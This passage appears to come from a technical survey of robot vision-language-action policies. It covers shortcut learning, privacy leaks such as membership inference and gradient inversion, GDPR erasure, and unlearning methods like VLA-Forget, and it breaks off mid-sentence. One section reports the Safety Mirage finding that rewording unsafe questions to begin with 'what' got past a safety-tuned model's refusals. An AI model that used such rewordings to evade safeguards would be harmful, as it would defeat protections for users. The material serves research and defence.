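Deleting any single recording changes almost nothing, so searching for the most harmful one does not reveal the cause of the shortcut. Exact unlearning would not help either, because a policy retrained on the other 99 recordings would probably learn the same shortcut. Deleting all the "left" recordings creates the opposite shortcut. Deleting 80 of them balances the data, but any 80 would do, and the developer loses four fifths of the examples of how to grasp a cup. Increasing the model's error on the "left" recordings would be worse, since it could stop the robot from reaching left when the requested cup is there.

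Adding 80 recordings with the requested cup on the right balances the data without discarding any of it, but someone has to make the new recordings. Giving the existing ten more weight avoids that work, but the policy still trains on only ten such scenes and can memorise them.

Xing and colleagues tested the effect of added recordings on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, then told it to do each task with the camera in the other position. The policy succeeded in 20% of attempts and often did the task it had been trained on from that camera position instead. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. None of the new recordings showed the original tasks from the swapped positions, so the developer did not have to record every missing combination. Computer-generated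 views from the other camera position also raised success, from 20% to 55%.

More varied training data can make a policy generalise worse if each variation appears with only one task. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One small VLA's success on new combinations fell to zero because each viewpoint now identified a single task. They did not establish which shortcuts policies learn from the whole of Open X-Embodiment, and developers cannot record counterexamples to a shortcut that nobody has identified.

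Changing the training method may reduce the need to identify each coincidence in the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) introduces task scrubbing, which discourages the policy from using visual cues to guess the task. It often eliminated visual shortcuts in simulation and on real robots, but it applies during training and does not delete shortcuts from a finished policy.

### Two results from vision-language models

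Added training examples can teach a model new shortcuts. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, after other researchers had fine-tuned it to refuse unsafe questions. In the fine-tuning data, more than 80% of the safe questions began with "what", while "share" appeared only in unsafe ones. The model learned to rely partly on these words when deciding whether to refuse. It gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe questions as originally worded. When Chen, Yao and colleagues tried three rewordings of each question, all beginning with "what", at least one got a harmful answer for 55% of the questions. Starting harmless questions with "share" raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 91.8%.

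The same could happen to a robot. If a mannequin appeared in every added recording of the arm turning back, as in HazardArena's handover task, the policy could learn to stop for mannequins but not for people. To prevent this, the recordings would need to vary everything except the danger and to include harmless scenes with the same mannequin.

*Safety Mirage* also tested unlearning as an alternative to teaching refusals. One method scrambled the original model's internal representation of unsafe questions. After this, the "what" rewording raised harmful answers only from 1.3% to 10.2%, and the "share" rewording raised refusals of harmless questions only from 1.3% to 7.6%. This suggests that unlearning can avoid creating a shortcut. It does not show that unlearning can delete one, because the researchers applied it to the original model, which had never learned to link those words with refusal.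 The unlearned model rarely refused, and instead gave irrelevant answers to 94% of the unsafe questions in their original wording. Such answers are usually harmless as text, but a robot that responded with irrelevant arm movements might cause harm.

A method called PURGE does try to delete existing associations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that report an object because the background suggests it, such as a boat because there is water. If $c$ is the object's name, $o$ the visible evidence of the object and $z$ the background, the aim is

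$$P_{\theta'}(c \mid z) \to 0 \quad\text{while}\quad P_{\theta'}(c \mid o) \approx P_{\theta}(c \mid o)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the edit. In one version, the forget set contains pictures with the suggestive background but no object, and the edit makes the answer "yes, it is there" less likely. The retain set contains pictures of the object without that background. The forget set is therefore made of counterexamples and not of the training records that taught the association.

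When the object was absent from the picture, the unedited model wrongly reported it as present in 56% to 65% of cases, compared with 12% to 23% for the edited versions. The edit introduced few new mistakes. In one test of 4,000 questions, it corrected 940 answers and made 12 correct answers wrong.

Much of this gain may come from the counterexamples. One experiment used pictures of birds whose usual background, land or water, is a misleading clue to the species. On the type of picture where each model did worst, PURGE raised accuracy from 44.9% to 79.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.1%. PURGE had a larger advantage in average accuracy, with 90.9% against 81.3% for fine-tuning.

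For the two cups, a forget set in PURGE's style would pair the mistaken reach to the left with scenes where the requested cup is on the right. The retain set would include correct reaches to the right, and should also include correct reaches to the left so the robot keeps that skill. Building these sets requires knowing what the shortcut is, but doesn't require finding a faulty recording.

The results are less likely to carry over to robots. If an edit makes a model less likely to answer "yes", it can answer "no", but a robot made less likely to reach left can still make many other movements, some of them unsafe. A developer can also mask the background of a photograph, but hiding a cup's position would leave the robot unable to grasp it. The PURGE paper warns that the method may work less well when an object is hard to separate from its background, and separating an object from its position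 is even harder.

In the closest test on VLAs, *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) targeted a different false association, in which policies close the gripper on air and then continue as if they had the object. They built the forget set from the policies' own failed rollouts, so they didn't need to find the training records responsible. In simulation, the average share of rollouts with this error fell from 55.0% to 33.5%. Lee and colleagues did not trace the error to a coincidence in the demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the same approach would remove a learned preference for the left-hand cup. Even if it did, further fine-tuning on similarly unbalanced recordings could bring the preference back.

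## What private information can a robot's policy reveal?

Robot demonstrations also record the people who make them, the places where they live and work, and anyone who walks past. A policy trained on these recordings can reveal some of this information to people who run it, even after the developer has deleted the recordings. Experiments show that outsiders can often tell whether a particular recording was in a VLA's fine-tuning data, and that anyone who watches a personalised policy in use can learn its user's preferences. No comparable evidence yet shows that someone could use a finished robot policy to identify a person by movement style or to recover camera images.

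### What the recordings contain

A robot's camera records the room as well as the task. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act physically, lists audio, depth maps, force readings, gestures, household layouts and interaction histories among the data that robots collect. A week of kitchen recordings could show when a family eats, which medicines are on the counter and who visits. The visitors may never learn that they are in a training set. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) notes that robots will have lasting access to homes, hospitals and factories, so the recording could continue after one session.

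Companies already collect such data on a large scale. Physical Intelligence did so in people's homes for its 2025 model π0.5. In New York, the start-up Shift cleans homes for free if it can film the work with head-mounted cameras, according to the OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026). Shift reportedly anonymises personal data. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* (Hadid, 2026) reports that men and women across India earn money by filming their own housework.

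Workplaces are another source of private information. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) describes thousands of factory workers who wear body cameras that record every movement. AI companies buy the footage to develop robots for factories and warehouses, and many of the workers fear surveillance. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator whose job can involve steering a robot to pour the same cup of coffee for eight hours a day, which produces a detailed record of how one person moves.

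Remote operation is also coming to private homes. The humanoid 1X NEO, due in American homes in late 2026, cannot yet work fully on its own. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that operators will control it at first, which raises doubts about users' privacy.

Withholding the raw images doesn't fully protect privacy. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) studied a home robot that shares only a reduced description of its surroundings, and found that the description can still reveal private facts. A trained policy can leak information even if the robot shares no data and outsiders can only observe its movements.

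### Four different leaks

Researchers have studied privacy in robot models much less than security. Gong and colleagues list 25 representative studies of security risks in the models themselves but only five of privacy risks. The five privacy studies cover different leaks, which require different kinds of access.

| What someone learns | What they need | Evidence for finished robot policies |
|---|---|---|
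| Whether a recording was in the training data | A copy of the recording, or at least its images, and a way to run the policy on them | Shown for VLAs in simulation and for a small policy on a real arm |
| A user's preferences | A chance to run or watch the personalised policy | Shown for small policies, including on a real arm |
| Who made a demonstration, from movement style | Other samples of that person's movements | Not shown, although the recorded movements themselves can identify an operator |
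| What the camera saw | A way to work backwards from the weights to the images | Not shown, although researchers have rebuilt images from updates shared during training |

### Whether a recording was used

Suppose Nadia has moved out of the shared flat and suspects that the robot's manufacturer trained on one of her dishwasher recordings. She still has a copy, so she can feed its images and instruction to the policy one step at a time and compare the policy's movements with those in the recording. Policies tend to reproduce movements from their training data more closely than movements they have never seen, so a very close match suggests that the recording was in the data.

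This is membership inference. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if the recording shows the care of a particular patient. It can also help someone prove that a company used a dataset without permission. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, carried out the first systematic study of it on VLAs. Their main score for a single step is

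$$s(o,\ell,a) = -\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the recorded movement, $\hat a$ is the policy's movement for the same image $o$ and instruction $\ell$, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences across all dimensions of the movement. The minus sign makes a closer match score higher. For a whole recording, the tester averages the scores of its steps. Anything above a chosen threshold counts as a member of the training data.

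For each of the four main groups of LIBERO tasks, Peng and colleagues split the demonstrations in half, fine-tuned a model on one half and kept the other half as non-members. Each fine-tuning set had between 190 and 226 demonstrations. The tests used 10,000 single steps and 100 whole demonstrations from each half. Both halves show the same tasks, so recognising a familiar task is not enough to tell them apart.

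They measured success mainly by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every member scores above every non-member.

The table gives the average AUC across the four groups for scores that use only the policy's movements, not its internal probabilities. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces action tokens.

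| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded movement, single step | 0.923 | 0.973 | 0.930 |
| Same distance, averaged over a whole demonstration | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Smoothness of the policy's movements | 0.999 | 0.608 | 0.574 |
| Curvature of the policy's movements | 0.999 | 0.720 | 0.642 |

For OpenVLA and π0.5, whole demonstrations are easier to detect than single steps. A policy may closely match one step of a common reaching motion by chance, but it is unlikely to do so for a hundred steps in a row.

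The smoothness and curvature scores don't require the recorded movements, so someone with only the video and the instruction could compute them. Smoothness measures how much the policy's movement changes from one step to the next, and curvature measures how abruptly that change varies. Both scores detect membership almost perfectly on OpenVLA, which apparently moves more steadily through scenes it trained on. On π0-FAST and π0.5, smoothness is only slightly better than guessing. Peng and colleagues' claim that movement patterns alone reveal membership therefore holds for one of the three models.

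These are called black-box tests because the tester doesn't need the weights. The tester still needs to choose the images the policy receives. A customer who runs a model over the internet could probably do that, but a guest watching the robot load a dishwasher could not.

#### How much a positive result proves

AUC is a poor guide to the number of false alarms, which matter when a positive result amounts to an accusation. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-member steps, the distance score detects 70% of OpenVLA's member steps but only 33% of π0.5's, although the AUC for π0.5 is slightly higher. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 steps, of which 100 were in OpenVLA's training data. The test would flag about 70 of those 100 and about 99 of the other 9,900, so most of the flagged steps would be false alarms.

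The results for whole demonstrations look much stronger, but the test is small. Peng and colleagues report detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With 100 non-member demonstrations, a single false alarm would be a rate of 1%, so these are detection rates with no false alarms in the sample. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The leak comes from the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the distance score could not separate the two halves of the one group tested (AUC 0.505). The AUC reached 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000, while the policy's success rate rose from 60% at 1,000 steps to around 70% later. Stopping early would therefore give up some skill for a modest gain in privacy.

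Heavy repetition probably contributes. In the group just mentioned, OpenVLA trained on 216 demonstrations for 25,000 training steps, with 128 examples per step. That is almost 15,000 examples per demonstration, so it would have gone through a 100-step demonstration about 150 times, compared with 27 times in its original training. Peng and colleagues did not test whether recordings from that original training are detectable, because experiments on that scale cost too much.

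All their data is also simulated. Recordings from real homes differ more from one another, which might make each one easier to recognise, but a policy trained on a larger and more varied dataset might also retain less of each recording. The only evidence from real robots is the membership test that Li and colleagues ran on a much smaller policy.

#### What protection costs

A policy leaks information about a recording partly through the precision of its movements, so defences that make them less precise also make the robot clumsier. Peng and colleagues tested five defences on OpenVLA in one group of tasks. Adding random noise to the movements or rounding them reduced the leak, but the robot also succeeded far less often. Disturbing the camera image had a similar effect.

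Two defences reduced task success less. Switching off random parts of the network while the robot runs lowered the single-step AUC from about 0.92 to 0.72, and the policy still succeeded in 67.2% of rollouts. Choosing action tokens partly at random lowered the AUC only to 0.85, and the policy succeeded in 72% to 74% of rollouts. Someone who averages the scores over a whole demonstration might recover part of what these defences hide.

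Hiding the model's probabilities isn't enough either. When Peng and colleagues gave OpenVLA finer action tokens, 512 per dimension instead of 64, the score of a test based on the recorded tokens' probability fell from 0.91 to 0.76, but the score of the test based on movements stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

### What a personalised robot shows about its user

Anyone who can run and watch a robot that has adapted to a user can learn that user's preferences, even without a copy of the recordings. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that can already make a hamburger and then learns one person's choice of ingredients and hygiene routine. The next person to use the robot sees those choices. Securing or deleting the demonstrations doesn't help, because the behaviour itself contains the information.

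A robot that always leaves out pork, weighs every portion or fetches tablets at eight each morning may reveal something about its user's religion or health, which is more sensitive than their favourite sandwich.

Christie and colleagues asked 12 people to each choose a username and password and order a sandwich. A robot arm then assembled sandwiches in response to the participant's password, a random one and one that differed from the participant's by a single bit. The researchers counted it as a leak if a wrong password produced the participant's order. Their method, which ties the personal behaviour to the right password, leaked less than two more conventional designs, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

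The networks in the study's simulated robot tasks had only about 50,000 to 100,000 parameters, so the study doesn't show how much a VLA with billions of parameters would reveal after learning from a few corrections. But whatever the model's size, if personalisation works and nothing restricts access to it, other users can see the resulting behaviour.

How easy it is to remove a user's preference depends on where the robot stores it. Gong and colleagues describe TidyBot, a household robot that uses a language model to summarise a few examples into rules about where a person keeps things. A user could delete one of these written rules. Removing a preference from a policy's weights is harder, and the preference may have spread into other users' corrections, as in Pathak and Krishna's simulations.

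### Who was steering the robot

An operator's movements can identify them. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020) used this for security, with software that learned how the genuine operator moves and checked the movement data on the robot's side for impostors. In a user study with a simulated robot, the software recognised operators with high accuracy. A company that holds raw demonstrations could therefore probably work out which ones came from the same person, even with the names removed. This evidence is about recordings, though, and a policy trained on many operators might average their styles away.

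Gong and colleagues' review cites a study of surgeons as evidence that a model can identify people. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, trained a model to predict a surgeon's next gestures, such as positioning a needle, from video, a task description and a list of numbers representing the surgeon. The model doesn't control a robot. In one version, a language model produced those numbers from a short text containing the surgeon's ID and average skill rating. This version predicted gestures with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a version that learned the numbers from scratch.

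Zhan and Moore then ran a membership test and report a perfect AUC of 1.000 for the version with skill ratings. The test measured only how well the numbers used for real surgeons could be told apart from artificial ones, not whether a surgeon could be identified from a sequence of gestures. The real numbers came from sentences that all followed the same template, so they may be easy to distinguish from artificial ones regardless of what the model learned about movement. For the version that learned the numbers from scratch, the AUC was 0.469, no better than guessing.

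Identification from a policy's own movements remains plausible because some policies replay their training data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. It was a diffusion policy, which builds movements out of random noise much as π0.5 does. They then scored its movements with

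$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{new movement},\ \text{closest demonstration})}{d(\text{closest},\ \text{second-closest demonstration})}$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matched points. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. The policy scored close to 1 even when the camera showed unfamiliar objects. When it showed a picture of a cat or a dog, the arm still made a movement that closely resembled one of the 30 demonstrations.

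Someone without any of the recordings could thus recover movements from them and try to match those movements to a known operator. He and colleagues did not attempt the matching. They see the memorisation as useful for control and expect policies trained on much more data to rely on it less.

### Whether anyone can recover the images

He and colleagues recovered movements rather than images of the room. The closest evidence on images comes from robots that are still learning. In some systems, each robot keeps its camera images and sends a central server only gradients, which are lists of weight changes computed from its latest experience. Gong and colleagues count this arrangement, known as federated learning, among the few privacy protections for robot models, and cite a version for VLAs. But a gradient depends on the image that produced it, so the server may be able to reconstruct the image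 from the gradient.

*Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023) reconstructed images and actions in this way. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made the attack faster and more accurate by using the similarity between successive camera images. Its tests used simulated robots that learned by trial and error to navigate through homes, with images of 84 by 84 pixels and five possible actions.

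The actions are surprisingly easy to recover. For each action $k$, the server adds up the gradient entries in the policy's last layer that belong to it. Leaving aside a small term that some training methods add, the sum is

$$\sigma_k = \hat A\,\lVert h\rVert_1\,\bigl(\pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k=a]\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability the policy gave to action $k$, and the last term is 1 for the action $a$ that the robot took and 0 for the others, so the bracket is negative for that action and positive for the rest. $\hat A$ measures how much better than expected the action turned out, and $h$ is the input to the last layer. Both scale all the sums equally, so the action the robot took is the one whose sum has the opposite sign to the others. Bhujel and colleagues' trained attack recovered the actions without error in the main test.

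To reconstruct the images, the attacker trains a network on gradients from other, similar homes. In homes the network had never seen, the typical error per pixel was about 12% of the brightness range. Such images are too blurry to read a letter on a table, but they can show the layout of a room and its larger objects. Access to some images from the target homes made the reconstructions sharper. Discarding 90% of each gradient offered almost no protection. Limiting each example's influence and adding noise reduced action recovery to roughly chance, but Bhujel and colleagues did not measure how well the robots would still navigate.

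The attack needs a separate gradient for every step, in order. A server that received only the combined result of many steps would have less information to exploit. The weights of a finished policy are even further from separate gradients, because they combine the effects of a very large number of them. The evidence that images can leak is therefore strongest for training, and unlearning cannot undo a leak that has already happened then.

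### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. An organisation must delete someone's personal data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data, it used them unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for using them. Exceptions include legal claims and some research. The duty is fairly clear for stored recordings, but Article 17 doesn't mention trained models, so its effect on a policy depends on whether the weights contain personal data.

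In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In its view, storing only numbers doesn't automatically make a model anonymous. The likelihood of extracting the personal data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, must be insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

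The Opinion lists membership inference and the reconstruction of training data among the attacks a developer should test for, so Peng and colleagues' results would make it harder to call a heavily fine-tuned VLA anonymous. The results don't settle whether it is anonymous, because the Opinion sets no threshold, such as a maximum AUC, and the researchers' test works best for someone who already has the recording.

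Personalised policies look harder to defend as anonymous. The Opinion says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set cannot be anonymous, and gives the example of a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice. A policy fine-tuned to reproduce one identifiable person's habits seems similar, although the Opinion doesn't discuss robots.

The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so deleting the recordings is enough. If the model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure can extend to its weights, but the Opinion doesn't explain how to comply. It mentions unlearning as a possible response when someone reports that a model has memorised their data, but doesn't specify whether approximate unlearning is sufficient or how a developer could prove it worked. Retraining without the person's recordings is probably the safest answer, though it is far more practical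 for an adapter than for a base model.

Regulators have stronger powers if the training itself was unlawful. According to the Opinion, they can order a developer to erase the data concerned. If that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

Bystanders have the same rights as the person who made the recording, but those rights are harder to use in practice. The company may not know who a visitor in the background of a kitchen recording is, and Article 11 of the GDPR doesn't require it to collect extra information just to identify her. To use her rights, she would have to find out that the recording exists and help the company find her in it.

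In September 2025, after the Opinion appeared, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. It held that data with the names replaced by codes are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people. A company that receives a trained policy but not the list of operators might use this ruling to argue that the weights are anonymous in its hands.

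In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In February 2026, the Board and the Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject that change. The proposal also covers sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer finds in a model despite having tried to keep them out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from using them in its outputs or disclosing them. Under that exception, a developer could leave information about the contents of someone's medicine cabinet in a robot's weights, as long as the robot's behaviour never revealed it.

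## How is a behaviour removed from a trained policy?

Retraining is the cleanest way to remove the effect of particular recordings, but retraining a base model takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't help when no recording shows the unwanted behaviour. The alternative is to edit the trained weights, which researchers have done in three ways on robot policies: making the unwanted movements less likely, training the policy towards an acceptable way of doing the same task, and weakening signals inside the network that accompany the unwanted behaviour. Each kind of edit has one main study on VLAs, all from 2026, and none compares its method with the other two.

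### Raising the error on unwanted examples

The most direct form of unlearning is gradient ascent, which reverses imitation training on the forget set. It follows the slope of the error up instead of down, so the recorded movements become less likely. For a policy with action tokens, the error on one token is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded token $y$ given the image and instruction $x$. Lowering this probability from 90% to 1% raises the error from 0.11 to 4.6.

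Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the error keeps growing as the probability of the unwanted movement approaches zero. The weights that produce that movement also produce useful ones, so a long run of ascent damages both.

The method also leaves open what the robot should do instead. Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives each token $k$ a raw score $z_k$. One step of ascent on these scores, with step size $\eta$, changes them by

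$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,\bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\bigr)$$

where the last term is 1 for the unwanted token and 0 for the rest. The unwanted token's score falls, and every other score rises in proportion to the probability that token already had. Suppose a robot that hands over knives blade first gives 90% to bin 192 for the turn of its wrist and 8% to bin 191. Ascent mainly promotes bin 191, and the wrist turns almost exactly as before. Cross-entropy doesn't register the problem, because it treats a miss by one bin the same as a miss by a hundred.

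Plain gradient ascent has damaged policies in several robot studies, so researchers usually compare it with more cautious methods from language and image models. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates once the unwanted answer has become unlikely. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. SSD shrinks weights that seem unusually important to the forget set, without using gradient ascent.

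*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for simulated robots, lowers the policy's expected reward in states from the forget set. It is designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded movements and a reward for each. The policy has a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. TrajDeleter trains the policy to choose low-value actions in states from the forget set and high-value actions elsewhere, then brings the value estimates for the remaining data back towards their original values. On three simulated running and hopping tasks, it removed an average of 94.8% of the targeted trajectories, by the team's own test, in about 1.5% of the time that retraining takes. Li and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for policies trained purely by imitation, because they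 have no value function. It also treats forgetting as acting badly in the forgotten situations, whereas a retrained policy might handle them well after learning from similar recordings.

### How VLA-Forget chooses what to edit

VLA-Forget (Ranjan and Polyzou, April 2026) combines gradient ascent with several measures to protect the policy's other behaviour. Suppose a developer wants to stop an arm from grasping the red cup when someone asks for the blue one. The forget set contains examples of this mistake, the retain set contains ordinary tasks, and the boundary set contains cases similar to the mistake, such as the same table with a request for the red cup. VLA-Forget builds the boundary set by searching the retain data for the images and instructions that most closely resemble each forget example.

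The method then chooses which layers to edit. For each layer $l$, it computes two gradients, which show how the error would change if each weight changed slightly: $g_l^f$ for the forget set and $g_l^r$ for the retain set. In the image encoder and the projector, a layer's score is

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert g_l^f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert + \varepsilon}\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_l^f, g_l^r)\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

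where $\theta_l$ stands for the layer's weights, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ is 1 in the published settings. The fraction is large if small changes to the layer have a large effect on the unwanted behaviour. The bracket is 0 if every change that raises the forget error raises the retain error in the same proportion, 1 if the two are unrelated, and 2 if raising one lowers the other.

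For example, suppose two layers each have weights of total size 100. The first has a forget gradient of 4 and a cosine of 0.75, so its score is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The second has a forget gradient of 2 and a cosine of 0, so its score is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The method ranks the second layer higher because changing it does less harm to other tasks.

For the language backbone, the score is the size of the forget gradient divided by the size of the retain gradient. In the published settings, the method selects two layers in the encoder, two in the projector and three or four in the backbone. If the policy still shows too much of the unwanted behaviour, the method adds the backbone layer with the next-highest score.

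### Four goals and three stages

VLA-Forget then minimises a combination of four terms:

$$R + \lambda_1 V - \lambda_2 F - \lambda_3 M$$

The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The retain term $R$ grows if the policy predicts the retain set's movements less well or gives them different probabilities from the original model. The feature term $V$ grows if the encoder or projector starts to represent retain or boundary scenes differently. The forget term $F$ is the cross-entropy on the unwanted movements, and its minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent on this term. The mismatch term $M$ measures how far the policy's probabilities on the forget set have moved from the original model's, and its minus sign means that a larger change lowers the loss.

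The mismatch term discourages shifting to a neighbouring bin. In the wrist example, moving nearly all the probability to bin 191, which had 8% before, gives a mismatch of about 2.5, while moving it to a bin that had 0.01% gives about 9.2. The edit therefore favours movements that the original policy would almost never have made in that scene, which aren't necessarily safe. None of the four terms specifies the right movement for a forget example. A robot that stops reaching for the red cup will reach for the blue one only if it has learned to from other data.

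The retain and forget terms often push the same weights in opposite directions. VLA-Forget handles this with projected conflicting gradients (PCGrad). Suppose the retain term would raise weight A by 1, while the forget term would lower A by 1 and raise weight B by 1. PCGrad removes the change to A from the forget term's update and keeps the change to B. It also removes the part of the retain term's update that works against forgetting, so neither goal has complete priority.

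The edit itself goes into LoRA adapters, in three stages:

1. In the encoder, training weakens the visual cue that sets off the unwanted behaviour.
2. In the projector, it weakens the link between that cue and the words of the instruction.
3. In the upper layers of the backbone, it makes the remaining unwanted movements less likely.

Each stage freezes the adapters from earlier stages and ends early if the policy meets preset targets for forgetting and retention. The changes are stored in the adapters, so a developer can undo the edit. However, the original weights still contain the unwanted behaviour until the developer merges the adapters into them and deletes the old copy.

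The boundary set is meant to protect similar tasks, but it enters the objective only through the feature term, which compares representations in the encoder and projector. Both are frozen by the third stage, when training changes the layers that determine the robot's movement. The boundary examples therefore no longer influence the update, and only the retain set protects similar tasks.

### Results and single-component tests

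Ranjan and Polyzou tested the method on OpenVLA and π0-FAST. They used parts of Open X-Embodiment and a dataset for PushT, a standard task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The table gives the task success rate, then the violation rate, which is how often the policy did something unsafe or forbidden when given prompts meant to provoke such behaviour.

| Method | OpenVLA, Open X-Embodiment | OpenVLA, PushT | π0-FAST, Open X-Embodiment |
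|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 68% / 17% | 55% / 15% | 65% / 18% |
| SalUn | 71% / 12% | 60% / 11% | 68% / 13% |
| NPO | 74% / 8% | 65% / 7% | 72% / 9% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% / 5% | 69% / 4% | 75% / 6% |

VLA-Forget has the highest success rate and the lowest violation rate of these four methods in every column. Plain gradient ascent produces similarly few violations but reduces task success much more.

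They also applied the method to only some parts of OpenVLA, using the Open X-Embodiment data.

| Parts edited | Task success | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 65% | 12% |
| Projector | 75% | 15% |
| Backbone | 74% | 8% |
| Encoder and projector | 72% | 10% |
| Encoder and backbone | 70% | 6% |
| Projector and backbone | 77% | 6% |
| All three | 78% | 5% |

Editing a single part left more violations than editing all three, which fits Ranjan and Polyzou's view that unwanted behaviour is spread across the model. But the case for editing the encoder is weak. Leaving the encoder unedited made results only one point worse on each measure, and adding an encoder edit to a backbone edit lowered success from 74% to 70%. Ranjan and Polyzou say they include the encoder mainly to reduce the policy's reliance on visual triggers, not to raise success.

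The protective measures matter more. Without the feature term, success fell from 78% to 69%, while violations stayed at 5%. Success fell to 73% without PCGrad and to 74% when all the parts were trained together instead of in stages. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also had a large effect. A tenth of the chosen rate gave 80% success and 11% violations, while ten times the chosen rate gave 62% success and 3% violations. A developer therefore has to decide how much success to give up to reduce violations further.

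### Weaknesses in the VLA-Forget evidence

Ranjan and Polyzou motivate unlearning with private data and show illustrations of a robot reaching towards a person's hand, but the targets they document are simpler. In PushT, the forget set is a group of examples selected by an instruction that the researchers added to the recordings. In a separate benchmark, the target is a blue object. Neither target is a private record, and the paper reports no membership test, so the results don't show that VLA-Forget can meet a deletion request.

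The forgetting score is also hard to interpret. The paper's appendix defines it as the cross-entropy on the forget set, but the tables give values such as 93. Choosing at random among 256 action tokens gives a cross-entropy of about 5.5, and a value of 93 would mean that the policy gave the recorded token a probability of around $10^{-40}$. The published numbers must be on some other scale, but the paper doesn't give the conversion. A high score could also partly reflect the policy shifting to neighbouring action bins, which barely changes the robot's movement.

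Task success and violations would be better evidence, since they are supposed to come from rollouts. Ranjan and Polyzou define task success over rollouts on LIBERO, "Open X-Embodiment evaluation slices" or contradictory instructions. But the recordings in Open X-Embodiment can't show what would have happened if the arm had moved differently, so measuring success requires a robot or a simulator. Ranjan and Polyzou don't explain how they ran a policy in closed loop on these recordings.

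The results tables also lack rows for the unedited policy and for a retrained reference, so a success rate of 78% could be a small loss or a large one, depending on how well OpenVLA did before the edit. One measure that does compare the edited model with the original suggests considerable side effects. On Open X-Embodiment, VLA-Forget lowered OpenVLA's accuracy in predicting action tokens on the retain set by 21 percentage points. Some of those errors may be harmless because the predicted token is only one bin off, but this is still a large change in behaviour that the edit was supposed to preserve.

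VLA-Forget's lead over NPO is three or four points in success and three in violations. Ranjan and Polyzou put the typical variation between training runs with different random seeds at one to three points. VLA-Forget beats NPO in all three settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and its leads over SSD and SalUn are much larger. However, it is unclear how many runs the averages include. The table captions mention five seeds, but the list of settings gives only one and says the final paper "should report" results over five.

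### Redirecting the policy to an acceptable movement

If a policy has already learned a safe way to do a task, a developer can train it to use that way more often. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei et al., 2026) studies policies that have learned several ways, or modes, of doing one task. Its main example is a robot that hands over a knife, sometimes handle first and sometimes blade first. The paper's method, mode redirection (MoRE), makes one mode more likely and the other less likely.

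It starts with examples of each mode, labelled "handle first" or "blade first". A small network called a classifier learns to tell from the policy's internal state which mode it is about to follow. In π0.5, the classifier reads a summary of the vision-language part just before the action expert takes over. Wang and colleagues then freeze the classifier and train the policy on

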